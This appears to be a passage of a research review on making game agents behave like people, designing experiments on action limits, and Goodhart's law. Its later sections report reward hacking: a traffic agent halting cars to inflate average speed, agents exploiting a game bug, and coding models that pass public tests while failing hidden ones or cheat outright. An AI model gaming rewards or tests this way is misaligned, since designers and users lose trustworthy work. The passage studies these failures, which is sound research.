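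The best networks, which used only positions, correctly identified whether a person or an agent was playing 85% of the time in new recordings, compared with 58% for the worst. In every pair of a person and an agent, most raters had also identified the person correctly, so the best networks agreed well with them on these pairs.

All of the networks did poorly at predicting which of two agents people would find more human, and some of their rankings ran opposite to people's. This is a serious weakness, because a designer improving an agent needs to know whether the new version looks more human than the old one. The networks had learned only to identify who produced each recording, and the clues that reveal this may be ones no viewer would notice.

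Devlin and colleagues advise against using these networks as a reward. An agent trained to get a high score from a fixed network can exploit the network's mistakes without looking any more human.

### Confining the agent to human movements

A designer who has recordings of people doesn't have to list everything that looks unnatural. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents macro action quantization (MAQ), a method that uses recordings to restrict the movements an agent can make.

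MAQ cuts the recordings into short sequences, usually of nine actions. One neural network learns to summarise each sequence as one of a small set of codes, and a second, the decoder, learns to reconstruct the sequence from its code and the current state. During reinforcement learning, the agent chooses a code, carries out all the actions that the decoder produces and then chooses again. It can combine these sequences in new ways, but each one should resemble something a person did.

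Guo and colleagues tested MAQ on a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail, turn a pen or move a ball. People had recorded 25 demonstrations of each task by controlling the hand remotely. The researchers added MAQ to three learning algorithms, IQL, SAC and RLPD. IQL and RLPD also learn from the demonstrations directly, while SAC on its own learns only by trial and error.

To compare an agent with people, they used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of two recordings until they line up as well as possible and then measures the remaining distance. They converted the result to

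similarity = 1 − (agent distance − human distance) / (random distance − human distance).

An agent scores 1 if it is as close to the human recordings as they are to each other. An agent that acts at random scores 0, and one that is even less like people scores below 0. A second measure, the Wasserstein distance, compares how often different states and actions occur, regardless of order, and gave broadly similar results. Both measures use few recordings, because the researchers kept only a tenth of each task's 25 for testing.

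*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiMAQ, which extends the method with a second, finer set of codes. Luqman and colleagues tested it on the same tasks and asked 22 people to tell agents from human demonstrators. The table gives averages over the four tasks. The similarity scores are for states, meaning the positions of the hand and objects.

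| Method | Similarity to people | Task success | Judges mistook it for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.16 | 11% | 24% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 14% | 13% |
| IQL with MAQ | 0.64 | 39% | 32% |
| IQL with HiMAQ | 0.67 | 68% | 38% |
| SAC | −0.50 | 19% | 18% |
| SAC with MAQ | 0.56 | 28% | 33% |
| SAC with HiMAQ | 0.63 | 32% | 34% |
| RLPD | 0.11 | 68% | 25% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 0.56 | 52% | 37% |
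| RLPD with HiMAQ | 0.62 | 61% | 43% |

MAQ made all three algorithms behave much more like people. It also raised the success rates of the two weaker ones, probably because they had fewer useless movements to try. But it lowered the success rate of RLPD, the strongest, from 68% to 52%. On the hammer task, RLPD always succeeded without MAQ but only 56% of the time with it. Without MAQ, the agent had found a way to do the task that the human movements ruled out or made harder to learn.

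In the door task, for example, the agent trained with RLPD, the unrestricted method, pressed the handle with the back of its hand while pulling the door, and never gripped the handle. With MAQ, the agent held the handle, turned it and pulled. RLPD succeeded slightly more often, but judges found its behavior strange.

HiMAQ's higher success is harder to explain. The agent chooses among up to 64 fine codes, but the program replaces each one with the nearest of 16 coarse codes before it reaches the decoder, so the extra codes give the agent no additional movements in a given state. Yet when Luqman and colleagues had RLPD choose the coarse codes directly, using the same decoder, its success fell from 61% to 51%. If this difference isn't chance, the fine codes must make learning easier. The large gain for IQL comes mostly from the hammer task, where success rose from 0% to 87%.

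The judges' results are stronger evidence that MAQ makes agents seem more human than that HiMAQ improves on MAQ. Guo's team had 19 judges each compare every agent with a person once per task. Judges mistook RLPD for a person 24% of the time without MAQ and 39% with it, a gap that chance would seldom produce. In the later test, the figures for RLPD were 43% with HiMAQ and 37% with MAQ. If the researchers divided the comparisons evenly, each agent was in only about 53 of them, so chance could easily produce a gap of 6 percentage points.

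The later test also showed judges only the agents' better attempts. For each task, the researchers ranked an agent's 25 attempts by success and human-likeness and used clips from the top five. They did this for every agent, so the comparison between agents is fair, but a typical attempt would probably fool fewer people.

Guo and colleagues also ran a ranking test in which most pairs showed two agents. RLPD with MAQ won 71% of its comparisons and the human demonstrations won 74%, which they call comparable. But many of the agent's wins came against agents whose behavior looked nothing like a person's. When Luqman's team ran a similar test with only MAQ agents, HiMAQ agents and people, the human demonstrations won 71% and RLPD with MAQ won 48%.

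Recordings of people also have flaws. One judge mistook a human demonstration for an agent's because the hand overshot its target and corrected itself twice. The person was controlling a simulated hand remotely, and an agent trained on such recordings can learn awkward movements caused by the equipment as well as human movement.

### Do limits suffice?

MAQ is partly a limit, since the agent commits to nine actions at a time and can't react until they are finished. One of Guo's experiments helps separate the effect of this limit from that of the human data. RLPD with MAQ had a similarity score of 0.46 when it chose a new code at every step and 0.56 when it used sequences of nine, while ordinary RLPD scored about 0.1. Most of the gain therefore came from restricting the agent to human actions rather than from making it decide less often. Longer sequences mainly helped it do the task, raising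 success from 25% to 52%.

Human data alone doesn't make an agent behave like people, though. Without MAQ, RLPD still learns from the demonstrations, but it can depart from them and ends up only slightly more like people than a random agent. Imitation alone also does badly, because an agent that only copies people has nothing to guide it once a small error takes it to a state they never reached.

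Sun, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared the use of penalties and human data more directly in *Towards Building Human-like Smart Agents in Modern 3D Video Games*, which studied the shooting game PUBG Mobile. One agent was trained by reinforcement learning with penalties for unnatural behaviour, and another only imitated people. A third learned short sequences of actions from people, then used reinforcement learning to combine them, much as in MAQ. Thirty experienced players and developers identified which behaviours looked natural or unnatural, and the researchers counted these behaviours over 1,000 rounds.

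| Measure | Imitation only | Penalties | Human sequences and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving backwards without reason | 1,210 | 353 | 24 |
| Running into obstacles | 189 | 58 | 36 |
| Sprinting outside combat, which counts as unnatural | 13 | 71 | 116 |
| Rounds won | 82% | 95% | 100% |

The combined method did best on most measures but worst on sprinting outside combat. The agent with penalties behaved more naturally than the pure imitator on most measures. The table has no counts for human players, so it can't show how close any agent came to human behaviour.

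Limits and penalties can be enough to make an agent move like a person when the task is simple and the designer can spot what looks wrong. Milani's agent used no recordings, but people still had to know what to penalise. That is harder in a game with hundreds of possible faults, or with a hand that can open a door in many odd ways. In those cases, human data is probably the better choice, as long as training keeps the agent close to it.

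AlphaStar's action limit and human training data kept its average speed close to that of people but didn't give it a human style. An agent trained with MAQ could also lack a human style in a longer game, because it takes each short movement from people but chooses the order of those movements to earn reward.

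## Designing an experiment on a limit

An agent trained with an action cap may win fewer games because it plays the same strategy more slowly, or because it has learned a different strategy that wins less often. Many experiments so far don't show which, because researchers tested each agent only under the limit it had trained with. A designer can find out by testing every agent both with and without the limit.

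### Training and testing separately

The full design has four cells. The win rates in this example are invented.

| | Tested without the cap | Tested with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the cap | 80% | 45% |
| Trained with the cap | 72% | 65% |

When agents trained without the cap play with it, their win rate drops by 35 percentage points. Their policy hasn't changed, so the drop shows how much the cap hurts a strategy developed without it. Agents trained with the cap win 20 points more under it than agents trained without it, so they have adapted. If both groups had won 45% under the cap, the cap would only have lowered the score.

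When both groups play without the cap, any difference between them comes from training. Here, training with the cap lowers the win rate by 8 points. If the agents trained with it had instead won more than 80%, the cap would have helped training find a better strategy, as it may have done for AlphaStar. Comparing only the 80% with the 65% doesn't separate the cap's effect on training from its effect on play.

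The score alone doesn't show how an agent adapted. An agent might recover 20 points just by leaving out useless orders. The experimenter should also compare how the two groups play, preferably without the cap. Neither group's speed is then limited, so if one still plays more slowly or builds a different army, it learned to do so in training.

Removing the limit for a test works less well with a reaction delay or a restricted view. An agent that has learned to aim where its opponent will be in a quarter of a second will miss if its actions take effect at once. A network trained with a restricted view can't use inputs it never received in training. Giving all groups the same short period of further training makes the comparison fairer, but the agents may change their strategy during it, so the experimenter should test them before and after.

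### Why one strength isn't enough

AlphaStar's rating was highest near its standard cap on action rate and fell with tighter or looser caps. Comparing the standard cap only with no cap would suggest that caps help, while comparing it only with a much tighter cap would suggest that they hurt.

The useful range also depends on the game, as Braylan's Atari experiments showed. In *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016), agents playing Seaquest did about as well with 30 frames between decisions as with eight. In Breakout, even eight frames gave slightly worse results than four.

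A sensible approach is to halve the cap several times, then add more values wherever the agents' behaviour changes. To find a switch between strategies, the experimenter has to look at each training run separately, because near the switching point half the runs might learn fast control and half a planned attack, and their average would describe a mixed strategy that no agent plays. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem with the scores of 1,000 agents trained on Mountain Car. The average score was about −425, although most agents scored around −450 and a few around −250.

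### Discount and training time

Changing the decision interval often also changes how far ahead the agent looks and how long it plays during training. These changes can be large, as in the Street Fighter II experiments, where Nguyen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.94 and 10 million timesteps for every interval.

In these experiments, a timestep is almost certainly one decision. They ran on the platform from *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which is built on the software library Stable Baselines3. By default, one step on this platform lasts eight frames. Stable Baselines3's *RL Algorithms* explains that the library counts one timestep each time a copy of the game advances by a step, so the count doesn't depend on how many frames the step contains.

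Tallec and colleagues give the rule of thumb that an agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.94, this is about 17 decisions, however long each one lasts.

| Frames between decisions | How far ahead the agent looks | Weight of a reward 10 seconds away | Play in 10 million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 seconds | 0.0001 | 185 hours |
| 8 | 2.2 seconds | 0.01 | 370 hours |
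| 16 | 4.4 seconds | 0.10 | 740 hours |
| 60 | 17 seconds | 0.54 | 2,800 hours |

The agent that decided once a second could learn from a win ten seconds away, while the agent that decided every four frames gave it almost no weight. The slower agent also saw 15 times as much of the game. Either difference could explain part of its better record against Ryu.

The discount may also have encouraged agents that chose their own interval to choose long ones. Four holds of four frames multiply the value of what follows by 0.94⁴, or 0.78, while one hold of 16 frames multiplies it by 0.94. When the expected later reward is positive, an agent can therefore raise its return just by deciding less often.

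The correction is to fix the discount per second. If g is the weight of a reward one second away, an agent that decides every N frames, at 60 frames a second, should use

γ_N = g^(N/60).

Setting g to 0.63 gives the original 0.94 at eight frames, 0.97 at four and 0.63 at 60. If the interval varies, N is the length of each hold. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) uses the same kind of correction and adds up the rewards received during each hold.

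This makes the goal the same at every interval, but it doesn't make learning equally easy. Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated robot arm with PPO at intervals from 4 to 64 milliseconds. Correcting the discount, along with a similar setting called λ, improved results at long intervals but made them worse at short ones. With standard settings, agents that decided every 4 milliseconds failed to learn, partly because each update used experience from too short a period. The researchers got better results when updates covered the same length of time at every interval.

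An experimenter should tune the other settings separately for each interval, with the same number of trials for each. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the settings suited another interval. The final comparison should use wins or undiscounted reward.

The training budget is a separate choice, and it can be set in decisions or in game time. An equal number of decisions gives each agent the same number of examples to learn from and takes roughly the same computation, while equal game time gives each agent the same amount of experience of the game. AIcrowd's *announcement timesteps budget when using frameskip* required equal game time in a competition on learning from limited data, so an agent that skipped every other frame could make 4 million decisions instead of 8 million.

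For a question about strategy, it is best to report comparisons at both equal numbers of decisions and equal playing time. The experimenter can save a copy of the one-second agent after 185 hours of play, when it has made about 670,000 decisions, and test it against the four-frame agent, which makes 10 million decisions in the same time. If the copy already beats the four-frame agent, extra play can't explain the one-second agent's advantage. This check isn't perfect, because the learning rate in these experiments falls over the whole run, so an agent partway through differs from one whose training was meant to end there.

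The experimenter also has to choose what the agent does between decisions. *Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (2020) tested repeating the last action, doing nothing, acting at random and continuing a planned sequence. An agent that repeats a punch for a second may learn a very different strategy from one that punches once and waits.

### Measuring strategy

Two agents with the same win rate can play quite differently, so the experimenter should choose several measures of behaviour before training starts.

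| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Action durations | How long actions last in different situations, such as near and far from an opponent | One duration may suit the whole game |
| Variety of moves | How often the agent uses each move | Random play is also varied |
| Bursts | The most actions in any one-second or five-second window, and whether it fell in combat | Easy orders count as much as difficult ones |
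| Unit choices | The share of resources spent on each type of unit | A single opponent may favour one type |
| Resources used | Energy, tokens or tool calls per completed task | An agent can save resources by giving up on hard tasks |
| Unseen opponents | Wins against each opponent | An average can hide one lucky match-up |

Variety is easy to express as a single number. If pᵢ is the share of move i, the effective number of moves is 2^H, where

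H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

An agent that uses four moves equally has an effective number of 4. If it uses one move 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the number falls to about 1.2. Calculating this for each agent and for the whole group is useful, because agents might each rely on one move, but not the same one.

Scripted opponents are a weak test of whether a strategy is sound. Li and colleagues also trained exploiters, new agents whose only task was to beat one fixed opponent. They tested the best agents from several training methods, and even the hardest to beat lost 88% of its games to its exploiter. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. Training an exploiter for every agent takes a lot of compute, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest using exploiters with very long decision intervals, which take less.

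### Runs and opponents

A random seed sets the network's starting values and the random choices during training. Two agents that differ only in their seeds can end up with very different scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs with identical settings except for the seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly.

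The number of training runs matters more than the number of test games. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which about 5% of runs fail badly. A set of ten runs includes no such failure about 60% of the time, which makes the method look better and more reliable than it is. About 30 runs were enough to estimate average performance accurately.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) proposes choosing the number of runs by power analysis, which estimates how many are needed to detect a difference of a given size. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to measure how much the results vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is roughly

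n = 8(s/Δ)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If s is 15 percentage points and Δ is 10, the experiment needs 18 pairs.

This formula suits a comparison of the same agents with and without the cap. Agents trained under different caps aren't real pairs, even if they share a seed, because their experiences soon diverge. Comparing them takes about 16(s/Δ)² runs in each group, where s is now the standard deviation between runs. If s is again 15 points, each group needs 36 runs.

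The experimenter should also report two kinds of interval. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average and narrows as runs are added. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains a chosen share of agents, such as 90%, and stays wide if the agents differ. A designer who will use only one agent needs the tolerance interval. Very small samples are a problem for both. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that confidence intervals computed by resampling were too narrow with three runs.

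The experimenter should also split the opponents into three groups: one for training, one for tuning the settings and one for the final test. If the experimenter uses results against the final group to choose settings, those opponents no longer count as unseen.

### A complete example

Suppose a designer wants to test the claim that an action cap produces planning. The game is a simple two-player battle in which each side gathers minerals and builds soldiers. A player can also build a workshop, which uses minerals early on but later reduces the number needed for each soldier. Matches last one to four minutes, and the workshop takes 30 seconds to more than three minutes to save as many minerals as it took to build. Both times vary between matches, and the agent sees them at the start.

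Planning here means giving up something now for a larger gain later, but only when there is time for the gain to arrive. The main measure is how often an agent builds the workshop when it would benefit from doing so, minus how often it builds it when it wouldn't. An agent that builds it in 70% of the first kind of match and 20% of the second scores 0.5. One that has only learned a fixed opening, and so always builds it, scores 0. Agents are tested only on matches between two and three minutes long, which are left out of training so that agents can't rely on match lengths they have memorised.

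One group of agents has no cap, and the other four are capped at 8, 4, 2 and 1 actions in any one-second window. Every agent makes 16 decisions a second, and doing nothing doesn't count as an action, so the groups have the same discount, number of decisions and game time. The discount is 0.99 per second, which gives a reward a minute away a weight of 0.55. At 0.94 per decision, that reward would have almost no weight, and the workshop wouldn't be worth building under any cap.

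A sixth group has no cap, but its soldiers are weakened enough to lower its win rate about as much as a cap of 2 does. This group tests whether any disadvantage in combat leads agents to build workshops.

Each group has 30 training runs, and each run lasts 50 million decisions, or about 870 hours of play. All agents train against the same eight opponents, whose speed doesn't depend on the agent's cap. If agents trained against copies of themselves, the cap would slow their opponents too. Three other opponents are for tuning, and another five are for the final test.

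After training, each agent plays 200 matches without a cap and 200 under its own cap. Agents trained without a cap also play 200 matches under each cap. The designer records planning scores, wins, bursts, unit choices and the variety of orders. Agents in the sixth group also play with normal soldiers, so that the final comparison is fair.

Before the experiment, the designer chooses the main comparison, which is between the planning scores of agents trained with a cap of 2 and agents trained with no cap. Both groups are tested without a cap. A difference of at least 0.2 counts as support for the hypothesis. With 30 runs per group, the experiment has a better than 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 if the standard deviation between runs is 0.25.

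| Result for agents that trained with a cap of 2 | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| They plan more, even without the cap, and win more under it than agents that trained without one | The cap produced planning |
| They win more under the cap but don't plan more | They learned to ration actions |
| They neither plan more nor win more under the cap | The cap only lowered the score |
| They build the workshop in almost every match | They learned a fixed opening |
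| They plan more, but so do agents with weaker soldiers | A general disadvantage may be enough |
| They plan more at first, but uncapped agents catch up with longer training | The cap made planning easier to learn but wasn't necessary |

To check for the last result, the designer continues ten runs in each of the two main groups to 200 million decisions. The other caps show where the change happens. If planning increases at caps of 4 and 2 actions a second but disappears at 1, this would still support the claim, because an agent limited to one action a second may be too busy defending itself to build a workshop.

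## When the limit or the reward is the wrong target

Even if the experiment above shows that a cap makes agents plan, a designer can still choose the wrong cap or the wrong reward, and training will optimise whatever the designer measures.

Goodhart's law describes this problem. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the better-known version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, exam results usually reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure can raise their scores by cheating.

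Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and makes new ones to clean up.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the risk formally. Let J_P(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy reward, and J_T(π) its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

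J_P(π) < J_P(π′) and J_T(π) > J_T(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. For example, a robot's owner might value a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each but reward the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much to the owner.

Rewarding the robot for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is safe if it must either always clean a room or never clean it, but not if it can clean a room on only some days. Cleaning just the attic on 60% of days earns 0.6 points a day under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the bedroom on half of all days and the kitchen every day earns 0.5 points under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward, so the proxy favors the worse policy.

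Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. If an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. An action cap usually doesn't change this, because the theorem also applies to the capped game, which still allows infinitely many policies. But a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, and a cap can still help if it removes the exploits that training would have found.

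### A faulty reward or a faulty limit

A designer who limits an agent relies on two proxies. The reward stands in for the goal, and the limit stands in for a property such as human speed. AlphaStar's reward for winning matched DeepMind's goal, but the first cap on its actions still allowed bursts of superhuman speed. In Street Fighter II, the decision interval did slow the agents down, but they were rewarded for beating one scripted opponent, which they could do by repeating a few moves.

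A designer can work out whether the limit or the reward is the wrong proxy by imagining that the reward were perfect. AlphaStar would still have acted in bursts, because bursts helped it win. The Street Fighter agents would have had to give up their repeated moves, because a perfect reward would depend on beating many different opponents.

### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. In their four simulated environments, the agent controlled the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among cars that imitated human drivers, tightened or loosened social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, trained agents on them and measured the true reward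 separately.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward drop? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for illness | No | – |
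| Epidemic | No penalty for political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost to the patient | Yes | No |

The main experiments varied the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and, for five of the nine proxies, less true reward. In four cases, the true reward fell sharply at a certain size because the agent switched to a different strategy.

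The clearest switch in behaviour happened where a side road joined a highway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars join the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the side road, which raised the average speed. For example, suppose that one car joining the highway slows all 20 cars to 20 metres a second. If it stops instead and the other 19 travel at 25, the average rises to 23.75, but the stopped car never finishes its journey.

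In the epidemic task, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but the public would have faced strict rules before seeing many sick people. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, one emergency visit cost as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented.

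The researchers also varied three other capabilities, each in one environment.

| Change | Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Riverraid | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| More precise control of acceleration | Traffic | About the same | Fell |
| More testing for infection, so better observations | Epidemic | About the same | Fell slightly |

The Riverraid proxy in this table gave too little weight to smooth movement. It caused no drop when the researchers varied network size, but it did when they trained the agent for longer. A proxy that seems safe in one test may therefore fail when the agent becomes more capable in another way.

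A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards didn't prevent hacking either. The two were usually positively correlated across the policies the researchers checked, even in cases where training on the proxy lowered the true reward.

With the penalty for shooting, agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. A designer could fix the bug or reward forward movement. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

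Pan and colleagues wrote their proxies to be faulty, so their five drops out of nine can't be used to estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated rewards at random and made each proxy by blending the true reward with another reward. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That rate may not apply outside their small artificial environments, but the result shows that a proxy can be harmful without being carefully constructed.

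### Does coarser control protect against a faulty reward?

A traffic experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests that limiting an agent's actions might help when its reward is the wrong target. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Agents with larger steps, and so less precise control, earned about as much proxy reward as agents with smaller steps, and more true reward. But the experiment varied the precision of each action, not how often the agent acted, so it isn't direct evidence about action caps or decision intervals.

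Nguyen and colleagues did vary the interval in Street Fighter II and found the opposite effect. Long intervals made the repeated-move exploit easier to learn.

Long intervals may also encourage exploits that are rewarded only after a delay. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward dropped less when agents gave little weight to later rewards. A longer interval makes an agent look further ahead unless the experimenter corrects the discount, so it could make the true reward drop more.

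Recent work on language models is also mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents that write programs and can check them against public tests. Nearly all did well on the public tests, but weaker models did much worse on hidden tests of the same requirements. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, but never zero. More capable models hacked the reward less, probably because they can write a program that works instead of one that only passes the public tests. Pan's agents could not avoid the problem this way, because the strategy with the highest proxy reward was itself bad.

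*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives some support to the idea that limited ability prevents hacking. Every model compared cheated less on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, which the researchers attribute to cheating being harder to carry out. The models still cheated on the harder set. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes limiting learning itself, so that training can change the model only in a small number of directions. Tighter limits suppressed hacking more but risked preventing useful learning.

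None of these language-model studies varied how often an agent acts. Together with the game and traffic experiments, they suggest that coarse control helps when an exploit needs precision or skill and can hurt when the exploit is simple. A designer who doesn't know what the exploit will be can't rely on coarse control to protect against it.

### Searching less

Coarser control, a smaller network and shorter training all reduce the number of strategies an agent can try, which helps in some cases.

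Suppose a designer compares several policies and picks the one with the highest measured score. Each policy's measured score is V + X, where V is its true value and X is an error. V and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Since V and X vary equally, each contributes half of any given score on average:

E[V | V + X = s] = s/2.

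The scores have a standard deviation of √2. If m_n is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the best measured score is √2 × m_n on average, and the chosen policy has an expected true value of

√2 × m_n / 2 = m_n/√2.

With 10 policies, m_n is 1.54, so the expected true value is 1.09 and the designer overestimates it by 1.09. With 1,000 policies, both figures are 2.29. Searching less reduces the overestimate and the true value by the same amount. As long as errors behave like this, the designer should search widely and expect the chosen policy to be worth half its score.

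The conclusion changes if errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the score is exactly right for most policies, but one in 1,000 exploits a bug that adds an enormous amount to its score. This amount varies so much that the policy with the largest error always scores highest, whatever its true value.

| Number of policies | True value with normal errors | Overestimate with normal errors | True value with a rare bug |
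|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A designer who chooses from 100 policies probably won't encounter the bug and will get a very good policy. With 10,000 policies, at least one almost certainly exploits the bug, so the designer's choice is no better on average than a random one.

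Reducing the search from 1,000 policies to 100 therefore raises the expected true value from 1.19 to 2.27, if the same fraction of policies exploits the bug. But a limit can also remove mostly policies that don't exploit the bug. If one in 100 of the remaining policies exploits it, the expected true value is 0.92, lower than without the limit. Something similar may have happened with the long intervals in Street Fighter II.

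*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online essay, explains the difference between the two kinds of error. Under a normal distribution, values become rare very quickly as they get further from the average. Of the values at least 4 standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above. A very high score therefore most likely combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error. When errors have heavy tails, a single extreme error is the more likely explanation.

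El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved a related result for a true value between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. Stronger selection first raises the expected true value, then lowers it to that of a random choice.

These calculations assume that errors are unrelated to true value, but the two are often related. The stopped car on the side road, for example, scored misleadingly well because it had given up on the real task. In the normal case, such a relationship doesn't change the kind of effect that selection has, as Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that when errors are heavy-tailed, the relationship can make strong selection far worse than a random choice.

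They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the program shows. The test used to choose the program underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best test score had a true score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the version with the best true score.

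A designer can also stop training before the true reward falls. To explain why it falls, Karwowski and colleagues treat each policy as a point determined by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides. Training moves the policy towards higher proxy reward until it reaches a side. The policy then moves along that side, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

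A limit on useful work can push an agent towards work that only looks useful. For example, suppose x is the amount of useful work an agent does and y is the amount of work that only looks useful. The proxy reward is 2x + y and the true reward is 3x − y. At first, training raises x by 2 for every 1 it adds to y, so the true reward rises too. If x can't go above 1, the true reward peaks at 2.5, when x is 1 and y is 0.5. After that, training can raise only y, and if y reaches 2, the true reward falls to 1. An action cap can impose a limit like this. If a cap stops x at 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.25 and falls to −0.5 when y reaches 2.

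The researchers' stopping rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it needs an estimate of how far the proxy might be from the true reward. It was also cautious, losing an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. A designer should probably accept such a loss only where a drop would be very harmful.

### An average that allows bursts

Even with the right reward, an agent can respect a limit but lack the property the designer wanted. If the limit applies to an average, the agent can use most of its allowance when actions matter most, as AlphaStar did in battle.

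Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a similar weakness in the training of language models. Designers often limit a model's average KL divergence from an earlier version of itself, so that it doesn't change too much. Suppose the new model gives a particular answer with probability α, the old one gave it with a much smaller probability q, and the two otherwise behave alike. The divergence is then about

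α ln(α/q).

If q, the old model's probability of giving an answer, is one in a million, giving that answer 1% of the time adds about 0.09 to the divergence. If the answer exploits a flaw worth 1,000 points, this raises the average reward by 10. If another equally rare answer exploits a flaw worth 10,000 points, giving it 0.1% of the time raises the average reward by the same 10 points but adds only 0.007 to the divergence. The limit therefore favours rare, extreme exploits over frequent, mild ones.

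This works only if extreme exploits aren't too unlikely under the old model. Kwa and colleagues searched for such exploits in one reward model, a program that scores a language model's outputs, and the best one they found was extremely unlikely under the old model. Giving that answer 1% of the time would have added more than 13 to the divergence and less than 0.03 to the average reward, so the exploit, though possible in theory, wasn't worthwhile in that case.

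Researchers can check a game agent by measuring its bursts, as in the previous section, and comparing them with people's. The calculation takes little work, but collecting human figures for the same situations takes much more. Tightening the cap on the shortest window to the speed people reach in battle would also forbid the harmless fast clicking that professionals do elsewhere.

### Precision in place of speed

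An agent with a cap on one quantity can often make up for it with another. A cap on speed, for example, doesn't limit precision. Suppose a person gives four orders a second in battle and 60% of them hit the intended target, which makes 2.4 useful orders a second. An agent that gives orders at the same rate but never misses gives four useful orders a second. To match it, the person would need to give nearly seven orders a second.

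Pan and colleagues describe the same kind of shift in road traffic. If a city measures congestion only on its highways, a program can improve the figures by pushing cars onto local streets.

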